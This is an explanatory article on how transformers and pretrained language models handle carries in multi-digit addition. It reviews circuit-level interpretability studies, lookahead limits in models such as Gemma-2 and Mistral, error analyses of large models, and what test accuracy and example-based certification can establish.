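A deeper model can combine the columns' carry values in a tree. In 5555 + 4448 = 10003, the values from left to right are U, U, U and 1, where 1 means the column produces a carry and U means it does so only if it receives one. The first round combines the left pair into U and the right pair into 1, and the second round combines these results into 1. Going one column at a time would take three steps. For ten columns, a tree takes four rounds instead of nine steps, and doubling the number of columns adds only one round.

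Computer hardware uses the same idea in carry-lookahead adders, circuits that compute carries in parallel instead of one column at a time. In *A Regular Layout for Parallel Adders*, Brent and Kung (1982) describe each binary column by two yes-or-no signals, which record whether it generates a carry and whether it passes one on. A 1 in the three-valued rule corresponds to "yes, no", a U to "no, yes" and a 0 to "no, no". Brent and Kung prove that their operation for combining two pairs of signals is associative, and it gives the same results as ∘. With 16 columns, their tree finds the top carry in four rounds and all 16 carries in seven. They put the time for a 64-bit addition at 24 units, compared with 127 for a circuit that handles the columns one after another.

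The 2025 version of the transformer rule lacks this flexibility because it turns two uncertain columns into a 0. That causes no errors if the calculation starts at the units, where the lower value is always 0 or 1. But in 555 + 448, a model that combined the hundreds and tens columns first would get 0, and the carry from the units could no longer change that result.

### Why two layers could be enough

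A tree alone does not explain how a two-layer model adds 13-digit numbers. If each layer only combined pairs of values, two layers would cover at most four columns, and the model must also add the digits in each column first.

Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, studied how shallow transformers can reproduce step-by-step procedures with a limited memory. The network represents each step as a function from the old state to the new one and combines these functions before computing the state. For carries, 1 is the function that always outputs a carry, 0 is the function that never does, and U is the function that leaves the incoming carry unchanged. Liu and colleagues prove that a transformer can perform any such procedure with a number of layers that grows only logarithmically with the number of steps.

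Some procedures need far fewer layers. One layer is enough to track a memory that each step either overwrites or leaves unchanged, and a carry is a memory of this type. Generating columns overwrite it with 1, blocking columns overwrite it with 0, and passing columns leave it unchanged. No column flips the carry, so the network doesn't have to count flips. A first layer could therefore classify the columns and a second could find the carries, however many columns there are.

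An attention head in the second layer can look up a single position, so this layer doesn't need a tree. To decide whether a digit receives a carry, the head would find the deciding column, which is the nearest lower column that doesn't sum to 9, and copy its value. *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (2023) gives an explicit design for a two-layer transformer with one head per layer that performs a similar task, recalling the most recently stored value in a sequence.

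These results show what a network can represent, which may differ from what training produces. The lookup also has to focus more sharply as the sequence gets longer, so a network with fixed weights may handle ten columns but fail at a hundred. Liu and colleagues found that the shallow solutions their models learned often failed at lengths that weren't in the training data. The three-valued rule works for a carry of any length, but Quirke and colleagues trained each model on additions with a fixed number of digits, so their evidence covers only carries within that many digits.

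### Finding the rule's parts in a trained model

Quirke and colleagues treat each attention head or MLP at each token position as a separate component. Their five-digit model, whose answers include a sign, has 19 positions and two layers, each with three heads and an MLP, which makes 152 components. For each job in the proposed rule, they wrote down which digits a component should read, which answer digits it should affect and what errors disabling it should cause. A program then searched the model for components that fit.

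A component can classify the hundreds column only after both hundreds digits have appeared, and the model must classify every column before it writes the first digit of the sum. In one six-digit model, the program found all six classifications in time, but in no obvious order. The model classified the hundreds column before the units, and the two highest columns last, at the position of the answer's plus sign. This order is possible because a column's classification depends only on its own two digits.

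In the five-digit model, one first-layer head acts at the last digit of the question. Disabling it affected the hundreds digit and all higher digits, but not the tens or units, as expected if the head supplies the carry out of the tens column. The result also shows that the model stores information about carries and uses it for several answer digits, which a one-layer model cannot do.

Quirke and colleagues also examined the heads' outputs. Each output is a long list of numbers, so they used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the outputs vary most, to plot them in two dimensions. For heads expected to classify a column, the points formed three clusters: sums of 8 or less, sums of 9, and sums of 10 or more. A model that only distinguished generating columns from the rest would not need a separate cluster for sums of 9.

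The clusters are better evidence for the classification than for the combining step. A fully resolved carry has only two possible values, but three heads that should output combined values also had three clusters, matching the types of a single column. For the head at the last question digit, it is unclear whether the plot shows two clusters or three. Quirke and colleagues had no similar method for the MLPs, where some of the combining may happen.

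Kruthoff found the same separation in two-layer models trained independently on sums below 1,000. After the first layer, columns that summed to 9 formed a group of their own. Kruthoff then disabled parts of the second layer by replacing their output with zero. In each model, one second-layer head mattered more than the other, and Kruthoff calls it the decision head. The table gives the share of correct hundreds digits, averaged over six models:

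| Type of sum | Decision head disabled | Final MLP disabled |
|---|---|---|
| No carries | 52% | 90% |
| Carry from the tens column only | 100% | 14% |
| Carry from the units that passes through the tens | 100% | 12% |

Without the decision head, the models never missed a carry into the hundreds, but they added a carry to about half the digits that should not receive one. Without the final MLP, they omitted nearly all carries, whether direct or passed on. The attention heads had apparently resolved the short cascade before the MLP added the 1. These sums contain no cascade longer than 1, so they don't test whether the decision head would use the digits beyond a second column that sums to 9.

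### Changing the carry from inside

A component can hold information that the rest of the network never uses, so Quirke and colleagues used activation patching to check whether changing that information changes the answer as the rule predicts. They also used path patching, which changes a value only on its way from one component to another, to test whether the second component uses the first one's output.

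Patching showed that the five-digit model classifies the tens column again when it writes the hundreds digit, even though the carry it worked out for that column at the end of the question would be enough. It uses this stored carry only when the new classification disagrees with it, which can happen only when the tens column sums to 9. Quirke and colleagues think the model learned direct carries early in training and later learned to use the stored value, which also covers cascades. This order would fit with direct carries being much more common.

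They also recorded how the model responds to the carry input. The response is step-shaped, so the model treats the input as either a carry or no carry, with little in between. A rule with discrete values needs such a step because small inaccuracies could otherwise build up over many columns. But the step isn't evidence for the three-valued rule over the two-column rule, which also has to turn its signals into a yes or a no.

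Quirke and colleagues wrote out the five-digit model's calculation as pseudocode and matched each line to components of the model. A Python version of the pseudocode added a million pairs of numbers without an error. If the pairs were random, this tested the arithmetic thoroughly, because even the rarest of the 243 carry patterns in five-digit sums should appear about ten times. But it did not test whether the model works the same way. Two earlier accounts of the model had turned out to be wrong, and the formulas in the first also describe correct addition, apart from what looks like a misprint.

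The pseudocode also includes a step that the network cannot carry out as described. In this step, a first-layer head at the equals sign combines the thousands column with results that the first layer computed at earlier positions. First-layer heads read only the original tokens, so this head cannot use those results. Either the head recomputes the lower columns from their digits, or the second layer does the combining. The 2026 version favours the second layer, at the positions where the model writes its answer. Quirke and colleagues rate the evidence for this location, which comes from worked examples, as medium.

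### How many models follow the rule

The 2026 version covers 46 models, of which 29 failed on fewer than ten questions per million. Thirteen of these accurate models only add, two only subtract, and 14 do both. Quirke and colleagues found the same basic structure in all 27 that can add, with components for adding and classifying each column in the places where the rule needs them. They ran detailed causal tests on four models.

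The wide agreement mostly concerns the first half of the rule, classifying the columns. It is evidence against some other ways of adding, such as a head that merges all the lower digits into one weighted total, because that method doesn't require column types. But a model could classify its columns correctly and still combine them only up to a certain depth. The low failure rates for ten or more digits do not rule this out.

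Quirke and colleagues tested whether the components they had identified in one five-digit model were enough to perform addition. They kept those 48 components and disabled the other 104. The model retained 0.94 of its normal accuracy, compared with 0.00 when they kept a random set of 48. When they used a harsher method to disable the other components, the identified set retained only 0.62. Part of the first result may therefore depend on information that the milder method left in place.

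The random set is a weak baseline. It has about one chance in 200,000 of including any ten particular components, so almost any circuit with ten essential parts would fail this way. The result shows that the search found the right components, but their functions could differ from the ones the rule assigns them.

A retained accuracy of 0.94 is also weak evidence that the 48 components handle long cascades. Such cascades are so rare in uniformly drawn five-digit sums that the components could fail on every cascade of length 2 or more and still score above 0.94. Testing the reduced model on a carry-stratified set would show whether its errors are spread evenly or concentrated on long cascades.

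### Borrowing, and heads the search missed

Subtraction has a matching rule when the answer is positive. A column always borrows if its upper digit is smaller than its lower one and never does if it is larger. If the digits are equal, it borrows only if the column to its right does. Quirke and colleagues found components that make this three-way distinction in the models that both add and subtract, and many of the same components also classify columns for addition. A shared part of the last layer then produces the answer digit for either operation. Information about which operation to perform is spread over many internal values, none of which controls the choice alone.

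In two of these models, one for six digits and one for eight, the search also missed heads in the last layer that deliver information about borrows in subtraction. When Quirke and colleagues kept only the components the search had identified, subtraction accuracy fell, and restoring a small group of the missed heads brought it back. Several heads do this job, so disabling any one of them changes little, and a search that relies on such changes misses them all. Maps of other models may have similar gaps if nobody has checked them this way.

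### The head that should choose the deciding column

The largest gap in the evidence is at the step that completes the rule. Quirke and colleagues did not show that any head selects the deciding column, the nearest lower one that doesn't sum to 9. They know that the model classifies the columns and that the resulting carry reaches the answer digit, but they have not traced how it gets past a long run of columns that sum to 9. They also had difficulty finding the source of a carry by probing the internal values of larger models, which have more parts to examine. Among the two-layer addition models listed in the paper's 2026 version, the two for five digits use 37 and 46 components, the one for ten digits uses 72, and the one for 15 digits uses 151.

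Deeper models may not rely on a single head to resolve a carry. *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* notes that a second layer can solve its recall task by attending evenly to all the stored values of the right type, rather than to one position. In a small experiment, *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) compared two four-layer models that gave the same answers to two-digit sums but had very different attention patterns. The ordinary model spread its attention widely. The other, trained with a penalty that pushed it to use few connections, first attended to the digits of a column and then, in the second layer, attended to the carry only when it needed one. Two-digit sums are too short to show whether a head that attends to the carry this way would skip a run of nines.

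Research on multiplication has left a similar gap. Satariyan and colleagues copied an internal value between pairs of multiplications that had different carries into a column but, in nearly all cases, the same column sum. In a six-layer model, copying a single value after the fifth layer changed one middle digit to the one implied by the other carry in 84% of cases. A related test that copied values at every layer succeeded in 85% to 95% of cases with matched pairs, but in only about 10% with an average over unmatched examples. For another column, the carry appeared first at the neighbouring digit's position and only later at the column's own. The researchers did not identify the heads that move it there.

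To look for the selecting head in an addition model, a researcher could compare two sums that differ in one column. In 5555555555 + 4444444448, the units column determines the leading digit. Raising the second number's sixth digit from the right to 5 makes the sixth column determine it instead, although the leading digit is still 1. A head that selects the determining column should shift its attention from the units column to the sixth. Even if the model uses several heads to select the column, patching the sixth column's value from 1 to 0 in the changed sum should remove the leading 1, while patching the units column's value should not affect it.

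## Limited carry lookahead in pretrained language models

Most of the models described so far learned only arithmetic. Pretrained language models learn to predict the next token in a vast body of text, of which sums are a tiny share, and they normally write answers from the highest digit down. In *The Lookahead Limitation*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025) propose that these models decide whether a digit receives a carry by checking only the column to its right. This lookahead depth of 1 is one less than that of Quirke and Barez's one-layer circuit, although the language models have dozens of layers.

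Under this hypothesis, 147 + 293 = 440 is easy because the tens column sums to 13 and must produce a carry. In 147 + 255 = 402, the tens column sums to 9, so the model can't reliably determine the hundreds digit. Baeumel and colleagues assume that it adds the carry half the time.

Baeumel and colleagues arrived at the idea by training probes, simple classifiers that predict information from a network's internal values. As Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B wrote the hundreds digit, the probes recovered the tens digit of the answer far better than the units digit, which they got right less than 24% of the time at every layer. The researchers concluded that the models do not use the units column at this point. But the units column affects the hundreds digit only through its carry, and the units digit does not reveal whether there was one, since a 3 can come from a total of 3 or 13. A model could therefore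 represent the carry without representing the units digit.

### Five sets of three-digit sums

The main test uses five sets of 100 sums, each with a different carry pattern. The models answered directly, without written steps or tools. The table gives the share of correct hundreds digits, the first digit the model writes:

| Carry pattern | Example | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
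| No carry | 231 + 124 = 355 | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| Carry from the units stops at the tens | 236 + 125 = 361 | 100% | 99% | 96% |
| Carry from the tens | 252 + 163 = 415 | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Tens sum to 9, carry arrives | 246 + 155 = 401 | 77% | 94% | 68% |
| Tens sum to 9, no carry arrives | 256 + 142 = 398 | 71% | 80% | 75% |

As the hypothesis predicts, nearly all the errors are in the last two rows, where one column is not enough to determine the carry.

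The same two rows also show that the limit is not strict. A model that uses only the tens column cannot distinguish these sets, because the column sums to 9 in both. If it adds a carry in 70% of such cases, it scores 70% when a carry arrives and 30% when none does, and the two scores would also sum to 100% at any other rate. The actual sums are 148% for Mistral-7B, 143% for Gemma-2-2B and 174% for Gemma-2-9B. With 100 questions per set, chance accounts for only about 12 points of Mistral's 48-point excess. Some information about the units column must therefore reach the first digit, unless the two sets differ in another way that reveals the answer.

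Baeumel and colleagues suggest that Gemma-2-9B does better than expected on the cascades because it tends to add a carry in uncertain cases. But a bias strong enough to produce 94% in one row would produce only 6% in the other, where the model scored 80%.

The models' errors also differ from those of a rule that computes each digit separately. With a lookahead depth of 1, such a rule would answer 246 + 155 with 301, getting only the hundreds digit wrong. Baeumel and colleagues report answers like 391 instead. Once the model has written a 3, a tens digit of 9 fits better than 0, because a 0 would imply a carry into the hundreds. In the other direction, a model that wrongly starts the answer to 256 + 142 with a 4 may finish with 400.

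### The predicted accuracy

Baeumel and colleagues calculate that a one-column lookahead would get the first digit right 97.4% of the time. Two digits can have 19 different sums, from 0 to 18, and the model has to guess only when the sum is 9, so they compute (18 + 0.5)/19. This treats all 19 sums as equally likely. If the digits are drawn uniformly, a column sums to 9 in 10% of cases, not 5.3%, and the lookahead's expected accuracy is 95%.

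A model limited to one column could do slightly better by always leaving out the carry. The test used numbers from 100 to 899 with totals below 1,000. If the numbers were otherwise uniform, this strategy would be right about 96% of the time, and no strategy that checks only the tens column could do better. Measured accuracy on 5,000 sums was as follows:

| Model | No worked example | One worked example |
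|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 92.2% | 94.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 94.0% | 96.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.8% | 99.2% |

Gemma-2-9B scores well above the ceiling in both cases, consistent with its results on the ambiguous sets. The first version of *The Lookahead Limitation* tested the older Gemma-7B, whose score of 97.1% seemed close to the predicted 97.4%. When the prediction is calculated with the correct frequencies, Gemma-7B also exceeds it.

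Mistral-7B has the opposite problem. If the five sets are representative, its errors on ambiguous sums would lower its accuracy on random sums only to about 97%, but its measured accuracy without an example is 94%, so more than half of its errors on the first digit must have another cause. Its overall score is close to 95%, but its combination of errors differs from the one the hypothesis describes.

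Models have to guess more often when they add more numbers, because the incoming carry can be larger. For up to ten numbers with uniform digits, the share of ambiguous columns is (k − 1)/10, where k is the number of numbers. With four numbers, 30% of columns are ambiguous, and guessing at random in those columns would give 85% accuracy across all columns. Baeumel and colleagues calculate 87.8%, again by treating all column sums as equally likely. They found that their predictions were a close upper bound on the measured accuracy for two to eleven numbers.

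But a model with a one-column lookahead can exceed this bound, because some guesses are much safer than others. Suppose a model is adding four three-digit numbers and the tens column sums to 19. Any carry from the units brings the total to at least 20, and in uniform data a carry occurs 93% of the time. If the column sums to 17, only a carry of 3 brings it to 20, and that occurs 2% of the time. A model that always chose the more likely option would get the hundreds digit right about 95% of the time, rather than 85%. The measured decline could therefore reflect poor guessing or general difficulty with long columns, as well as a short lookahead.

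### Copying a carry into Gemma-2-9B

Baeumel and colleagues also looked for the one-column signal inside Gemma-2-9B, using MLP neurons that earlier work had associated with the tens digit. They copied these neurons' values in layers 28 to 31 from a run on 347 + 482 = 829, where the tens column produces a carry, into a run on 347 + 231 = 578, where it does not. If the neurons encode the signal, the first digit should change from 5 to 6.

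On average over 200 such interventions, the original digit lost 49.6 percentage points of probability and the digit one higher gained 48.8. The higher digit is the one a carry would produce, so this is good evidence that these neurons help pass a direct carry to the hundreds.

In both sums the tens column alone determines the carry, so the experiment does not show that the model lacks a signal from the units column. A test of the limit would compare 246 + 153 = 399 with 246 + 155 = 401, where the tens column sums to 9 both times and only the units differ. If patching some component changed the first digit of the answer, that component would be passing on information from the units column, two columns away.

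### Models that write three digits at once

Llama-3 represents numbers in groups of up to three digits, so it writes the whole answer to a three-digit sum as a single token. Llama-3-8B got every hundreds digit right on both ambiguous sets, so the one-column limit does not apply within a group.

To see whether it applies between groups, Baeumel and colleagues used six-digit numbers, whose answers take two tokens. The model has to write the thousands digit before it writes the lower three digits. They again used 100 sums per set, and Llama-3-70B, a version with 70 billion parameters, got these results:

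| Carry pattern | Example | Correct thousands digits |
|---|---|---|
| No carry | 111234 + 111514 = 222748 | 79% |
| Carry from the hundreds | 111721 + 111435 = 223156 | 67% |
| Carry from the tens passes through the hundreds | 111382 + 111634 = 223016 | 48% |

The drop from 67% to 48% is larger than chance would normally produce, so the cascade does make the digit harder. Baeumel and colleagues conclude that larger models have the same one-column limit, which goes further than these scores clearly support. The model got about a quarter of all digits wrong even in sums without carries, so many of its errors are unrelated to lookahead. There was also no set in which the hundreds column sums to 9 and receives no carry, so one cannot add the two scores, as with the three-digit sums, to check whether the model uses a second column.

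### Estimating the lower digits

A model might estimate the sum of the lower digits without adding them column by column. In 246 + 155, the last two digits give 46 + 55 = 101, just above the 100 needed for a carry. In 256 + 142, they give 56 + 42 = 98, just below it. A slightly imprecise estimate would get the carry right more often than chance in both cases but still fail regularly, as Mistral-7B and the Gemma-2 models do.

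When the tens column sums to 9, the last two digits can total anything from 90 to 108. If this explanation is right, errors should be common when that total is near 100 and rare at either end of the range. A model that doesn't use the units column would do equally badly across the whole range. Sorting the answers in the two ambiguous sets by their units column would test this.

Studies of longer sums suggest that models estimate the carry. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) examined the internal values behind wrong digits. When the error came from a wrong carry, these values lay close to the boundary between neighbouring results, while for other errors they were more scattered. *Close enough?* (2026), a paper on multiplication, describes a related result for ten-digit addition. Errors cluster where the "carry potential", a measure of how much the lower digits contribute to a column, is near a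 whole number. The idea did not transfer well to multiplication. For products of two-digit numbers in Qwen3.5-2B, a model of noisy rounding predicted error rates less accurately than a constant would.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) describe a similar division of work in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model estimates the size of a two-digit sum along one path and computes its last digit along another.

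### Close carries in larger models

In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) tested larger models on much longer numbers. They gave each model 100 random sums for every length from 1 to 100 digits and asked for just the answer. The models were Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemma 3 27B, all from 2024 or 2025, so the results do not describe the newest models of late 2026. Without code, every model became much less accurate as the numbers grew, and most already made a noticeable number of errors at 20 digits. Some of these models can reason before they reply, and Bie and colleagues do not report how much they did so, so hidden steps may have contributed to the answers.

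Many of the errors were of two kinds. One was misalignment, in which the model adds the numbers as if one of them had shifted sideways. For 555555 + 123456 = 679011, it might begin its answer as if adding 5555550 + 123456 = 5679006. Bie and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned if at least its first six digits matched such a shifted sum.

The other kind is a close carry error, in which the leftmost wrong digit is one too high and the column to its right totals 9, or the digit is one too low and that column totals 10. These totals include any carry the column receives. In both cases, a difference of one in the total would have made the digit correct.

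Close carry and misalignment errors together accounted for 92.4% of the errors by Gemini 2.5 Pro, 87.9% by Claude Opus 4.1, 77.5% by GPT-4o, 62.9% by GPT-5, 60.4% by Gemini 2.5 Flash and 55.6% by Gemma 3 27B. Close carries made up most of the errors by Claude Opus 4.1, but misalignment was more common for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5. Across all models, 9,347 wrong answers fit only the close carry pattern, 8,081 fit only misalignment and 543 fit both.

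Misalignment partly depends on how a model divides numbers into tokens. GPT-5 groups digits in threes from the left, which leaves a shorter group at the end unless the number of digits is a multiple of three. It was noticeably more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three, so it sometimes added longer numbers more accurately than shorter ones, a pattern that a carry rule alone would not produce.

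Close carries are also a broader class than columns that sum to 9. The column sum elsewhere in this text leaves out the incoming carry, while Bie and colleagues include it. The following four sums all allow a close carry error in the hundreds digit:

| Sum | Tens column sum | Carry in | Total | Wrong hundreds digit | Can one column decide the carry? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 246 + 153 = 399 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 4 | no |
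| 246 + 155 = 401 | 9 | 1 | 10 | 3 | no |
| 246 + 145 = 391 | 8 | 1 | 9 | 4 | yes |
| 246 + 162 = 408 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 3 | yes |

Under uniform sampling, 19% of columns total 9 or 10, and only about half of these are passing columns. A model with a one-column lookahead would always get the last two sums right. If the large models often fail on such sums, a short lookahead cannot be their only problem. A blurred estimate could fail on all four sums, because the last two digits total between 91 and 108 in each. Bie and colleagues did not separate the two groups, so we cannot tell from their error counts which explanation is correct.

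### Random slips and truncated rules

Bie and colleagues propose that the models err independently at each close carry, with a fixed probability p. A sum with n close carries is then correct with probability (1 − p)^n.

To test this, they selected sums with exactly 15 close carries, which typically have about 75 digits. They left out answers with other kinds of errors and set p to match each model's accuracy. The coin model predicts how many close carries the model gets right before its first error. The observed counts were often near the prediction, especially for Gemma 3 27B. Several models made fewer errors than predicted at the last close carry, near the units end.

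A model that slips at random differs from one with a truncated rule, even if both have the same accuracy on random sums. Take a rule with a lookahead depth of 2 that leaves out the carry when both columns sum to 9, and a model that errs on 1.9% of close carries:

| Question | Depth-2 rule | Random slips |
|---|---|---|
| Random ten-digit sums | 96.4% correct | 96.4% correct |
| 5555555555 + 4444444444 = 9999999999 | always correct | 82% correct |
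| 5555555555 + 4444444445 = 10000000000 | always wrong | 82% correct |

Both special sums have ten close carries, so random slips affect them equally, whereas the truncated rule always solves one and never solves the other. If slips vary from one attempt to the next, asking the same question several times and taking the most common answer will remove many of them. This does not correct the truncated rule's errors, because the rule gives the same wrong answer every time.

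However, the test with 15 close carries can't distinguish the two. In a long random sum, about 26% of close carries are passing columns that receive a carry, and a depth-1 rule that always leaves out the uncertain carry fails on exactly these. They are scattered almost at random among the other close carries, so the position of the first error would vary much as if the model failed independently at each close carry with probability 0.26. For a depth-2 rule, the equivalent probability is about 0.026. In both cases, the randomness would come from the questions, and the model itself would be deterministic.

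The direction of the errors is better evidence. A rule that always leaves out uncertain carries produces only digits that are too low. Bie and colleagues found that two combinations were far more common than the others: a digit one too high before a total of 9, and a digit one too low before a total of 10. The digits that are too high mean this rule can't be the whole explanation, but they don't exclude a rule that guesses in uncertain cases, as Baeumel and colleagues propose.

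Repeating each question would show whether the errors vary between attempts. If they don't, the cause could still be particular digits rather than the carry pattern. Changing the digits while keeping every column's type the same would test this. A truncated rule would fail on all versions of a long cascade, whereas trouble with certain digits would affect only some.

### Accuracy at increasing lengths

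By contrast, Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, rejected independent errors for every model they tested, both in addition and in two other repetitive tasks. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and Claude 4 Sonnet on addition with all tools disabled. If errors were independent and equally likely at every digit, a model with 90% accuracy at 20 digits would have 81% at 40. Accuracy instead stayed high for short numbers and then fell faster than that.

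The two findings are compatible if the error rate is roughly constant within one sum but higher in longer sums. Bie and colleagues fixed the number of close carries at 15, so their test would not reveal an increase with length. Hou and colleagues counted every kind of error, including any misalignment, and did not sort the sums by carry pattern. They also put ten problems in each prompt, so longer numbers made the whole task longer. Their result shows that a fixed error rate cannot predict accuracy at all lengths, but it does not show that long cascades cause the decline.

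### Written steps

Writing out the calculation changes the problem, because a model can start from the units and record each carry before it gives the answer. Dalton compared direct answers with written steps in Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, an open language model, after three stages of training. The stages were imitation of example answers, training on preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. The sums had two, four or six digits:

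| After training on | Answer only | Written steps |
|---|---|---|
| Example answers | 79.1% | 84.1% |
| Preferences | 83.3% | 80.8% |
| Checked answers | 86.9% | 93.1% |

Only the last gain is too large to attribute to chance. These figures exclude any sum for which the model failed to finish one of its two answers. That left only 63 of the 128 six-digit sums after the final stage, so 93.1% overstates how often a user would get a correct answer to a long sum.

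Dalton found that accuracy did not fall steadily as carry chains grew longer. Sums in which a carry crosses every column were the easiest group at all three stages (96.8% to 100% correct). Sums that look like long cascades but are not were the hardest (65.6% to 73.8%). A short lookahead would produce nearly the opposite order. But the full-length chains were less varied than the other sums, so the models may have recognised familiar patterns such as 9999 + 1. The scores also combine direct answers with written steps, so they do not show how either method handles long chains.

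The models were much less accurate when asked for the units digit first, although this order allows a simple carry rule. After the first stage, accuracy was 22.7% in this order and 81.6% in the usual one. After the last stage, it was 56.9% and 85.9%. The two formats used different sums, but that is unlikely to explain such large gaps. Small models can learn reversed output from thousands of examples, whereas almost all the numbers in a language model's training data are written the usual way.

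The written carries affect the answer. Dalton blocked the final model from attending to both the step that computes a carry and the step that uses it. This changed the corresponding digit more often than blocking two random steps did. Blocking only the step that uses the carry had little extra effect, perhaps because the model could still read the carry from the step before.

Written mistakes can persist in the same way. In ten cases, the first-stage model reached a wrong answer when it wrote out its reasoning, although both it and the final model answered correctly without writing any. When Dalton gave each model the faulty reasoning to continue from, the first-stage model repeated all ten wrong answers and the final model repeated seven.

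Controlling a carry inside the network was harder. Probes could partly read the incoming carry from internal values just before the model began its written steps, with about 71% to 74% accuracy, compared with 57% for always choosing the more common value. But when Dalton patched in values from a sum with the opposite carry, none of 64 attempts produced the complete answer that this carry implied. Baeumel and colleagues had more success in Gemma-2-9B, but their test was easier to pass because it measured a shift in the probability of one digit, while Dalton required the model to change that digit and write all the others correctly.

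### Code

A model that runs code doesn't need to resolve carries itself. Bie and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution, and it was the only system whose accuracy stayed close to 100% as the numbers approached 100 digits. It usually computed the sum with a short Python program. Its remaining errors occurred when it did not use the program or copied the result incorrectly.

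## What a high accuracy score establishes

Suppose a ten-digit addition model answers a million random questions without an error. If it fails on a share p of all such questions, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^1,000,000, or about e^(−1,000,000p). The chance drops to 5% when p is 3.00 in a million, so the true failure rate is probably lower than that. Quirke and colleagues give a slightly higher limit, 3.69 in a million, for each of their models that had no failures, because they use a two-sided 95% interval, which leaves a 2.5% chance beyond its upper end instead of 5%.

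Both limits apply only to questions drawn the same way as the test questions. Under uniform sampling, about 4.5 in ten billion ten-digit sums have a carry that crosses all nine columns above the units. A model could get every one of these sums wrong and still have a failure rate of about 1/8,000 of the limit. A random test would need about 6.7 billion questions for a 95% chance of including at least one of them. A tester who constructs these sums needs about 300 correct answers in a row to show that the model probably fails on fewer than 1% of them.

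Less extreme faults can also go undetected in a million random questions. A forward-output model with a lookahead depth of 6 would have a 17% chance of answering them all correctly, rising to 87% at depth 7 and 99% at depth 8.

### Competitions with a 99% pass mark

AdderBoard, the challenge that MicroAdder entered, has a much lower bar. Its maintainer, Papailiopoulos, requires 99% accuracy on 10,000 random pairs of numbers from 0 to 9,999,999,999. *About the Addition Competition* sets the same threshold for a similar contest run by the investment firm Paradigm. A model can therefore make about 100 errors and still pass. A forward-output model using the two-column rule (a lookahead depth of 2) would make about 357 errors and fail, but one using a three-column rule would make about 32 and pass.

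Both tests include ten edge cases, some with long carry chains, but these barely affect which models pass. Paradigm requires at least 9,900 correct answers out of 10,010, so a model can miss all ten edge cases and 100 other problems and still pass.

A perfect score is better evidence, because the model must also get the ten edge cases right. Eight of the 19 trained models on AdderBoard's leaderboard in April 2026 had a perfect score. But ten sums are too few to cover many cascade lengths and positions. The confidence limits above also assume that nobody trained on the test questions or used them to choose between models, and AdderBoard publishes the seed that generates its random questions.

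An imperfect score does not show what kind of error a model makes. Two trained models on the leaderboard score 99.69% and 99.97%, the scores expected from lookahead depths of 3 and 4. With so many entries, such matches can easily arise by chance, and models with scattered errors could score the same. The wrong answers would be more informative, because a missed carry makes the answer too small by a power of ten.

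AdderBoard also accepts models with hand-set weights, as constructive proof that a transformer can represent addition. *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) reports that an AI research agent designed one with five parameters in eight minutes. It answered all 10,010 questions correctly for each of three seeds. Together, those three tests would contain, on average, fewer than one random sum with a cascade of length 5 or more. The design is better evidence than the score, because the model gets its carries from the digits it has already written and anyone can work through its five parameters.

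### What a set of examples can certify

A tester might look for a set of questions that only a correct adder can answer without error. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis (2026) call such a set a certificate in *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization*. The number of questions it needs depends on which wrong models are possible.

Suppose the model must be one of ten forward-output rules, with lookahead depths from 1 to 10, that leave out the carry when they are uncertain. The sum 5555555555 + 4444444445 is then a certificate by itself, because only the depth-10 rule gets it right. Now suppose the model might instead add correctly except when the first number has one particular value. The tester then has to try all ten billion possible values, so a certificate needs at least ten billion questions.

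Back de Luca and Fountoulakis prove that a very small addition to a network can have this effect. They first consider threshold circuits, networks of gates that each output 1 when a weighted sum of their inputs reaches a set value. The circuit reads n binary digits and gives a yes-or-no answer. An extra gate can recognise one pattern in t of these digits and force the answer whenever that pattern appears. There are 2^t patterns, and each gives a different faulty circuit, which they call a deceiver. No two deceivers are wrong on the same input, so each example can expose only one, and a certificate needs at least 2^t examples. If t equals n, the tester has to try every input.

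The result for transformers requires one more attention head in the last layer and six more numbers at each position. It assumes a fixed input length, numbers of limited precision and heads that average only the positions with the highest score, whereas ordinary heads give at least a little attention to every position available to them. The theorem also covers all possible model weights, including ones that training might never produce. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis leave open whether the tendencies of training make certification easier in practice.

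Certifying a fixed error rate takes far fewer examples, but even a low rate allows many wrong answers. A ten-digit adder with 99.9999% accuracy can be wrong on 10^14 of the 10^20 possible sums. Only 4.5 × 10^10 of those sums have a full-length cascade, so the adder could fail on all of them and on thousands of times as many others.

### Trained models that passed every check

Back de Luca and Fountoulakis also tested trained transformers. Each model received two binary numbers and a proposed sum and had to decide whether the sum was correct. Each wrong sum differed from the correct one in a single digit. During training, the models also received the correct carries and column totals as targets, which is more help than most addition models get.

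The researchers accepted a model only when it made no errors on a fixed sample of training examples and another of validation examples. They accepted 150 models for each number length, then tested them on pairs of numbers that they had kept out of training:

| Binary digits per number | Validation examples passed | Held-out examples | Models with errors | Median errors in those models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
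| 8 | 32,770 | 163,840 | 1 | 2 |
| 10 | 240,000 | 3,145,728 | 10 | 5 |
| 12 | 280,000 | 58,720,256 | 44 | 15.5 |

The last test is about 360 times larger than the first, so it can reveal much rarer errors. The increase from one faulty model to 44 therefore does not necessarily mean that longer numbers made the models worse.

The validation results indicated the models' accuracy fairly well. Making no errors on 280,000 independent examples would suggest an error rate below about 11 in a million. The worst 12-digit model made 292 errors on the held-out test, or about five in a million. It was as accurate as the validation check implied, but it did not add correctly in every case.

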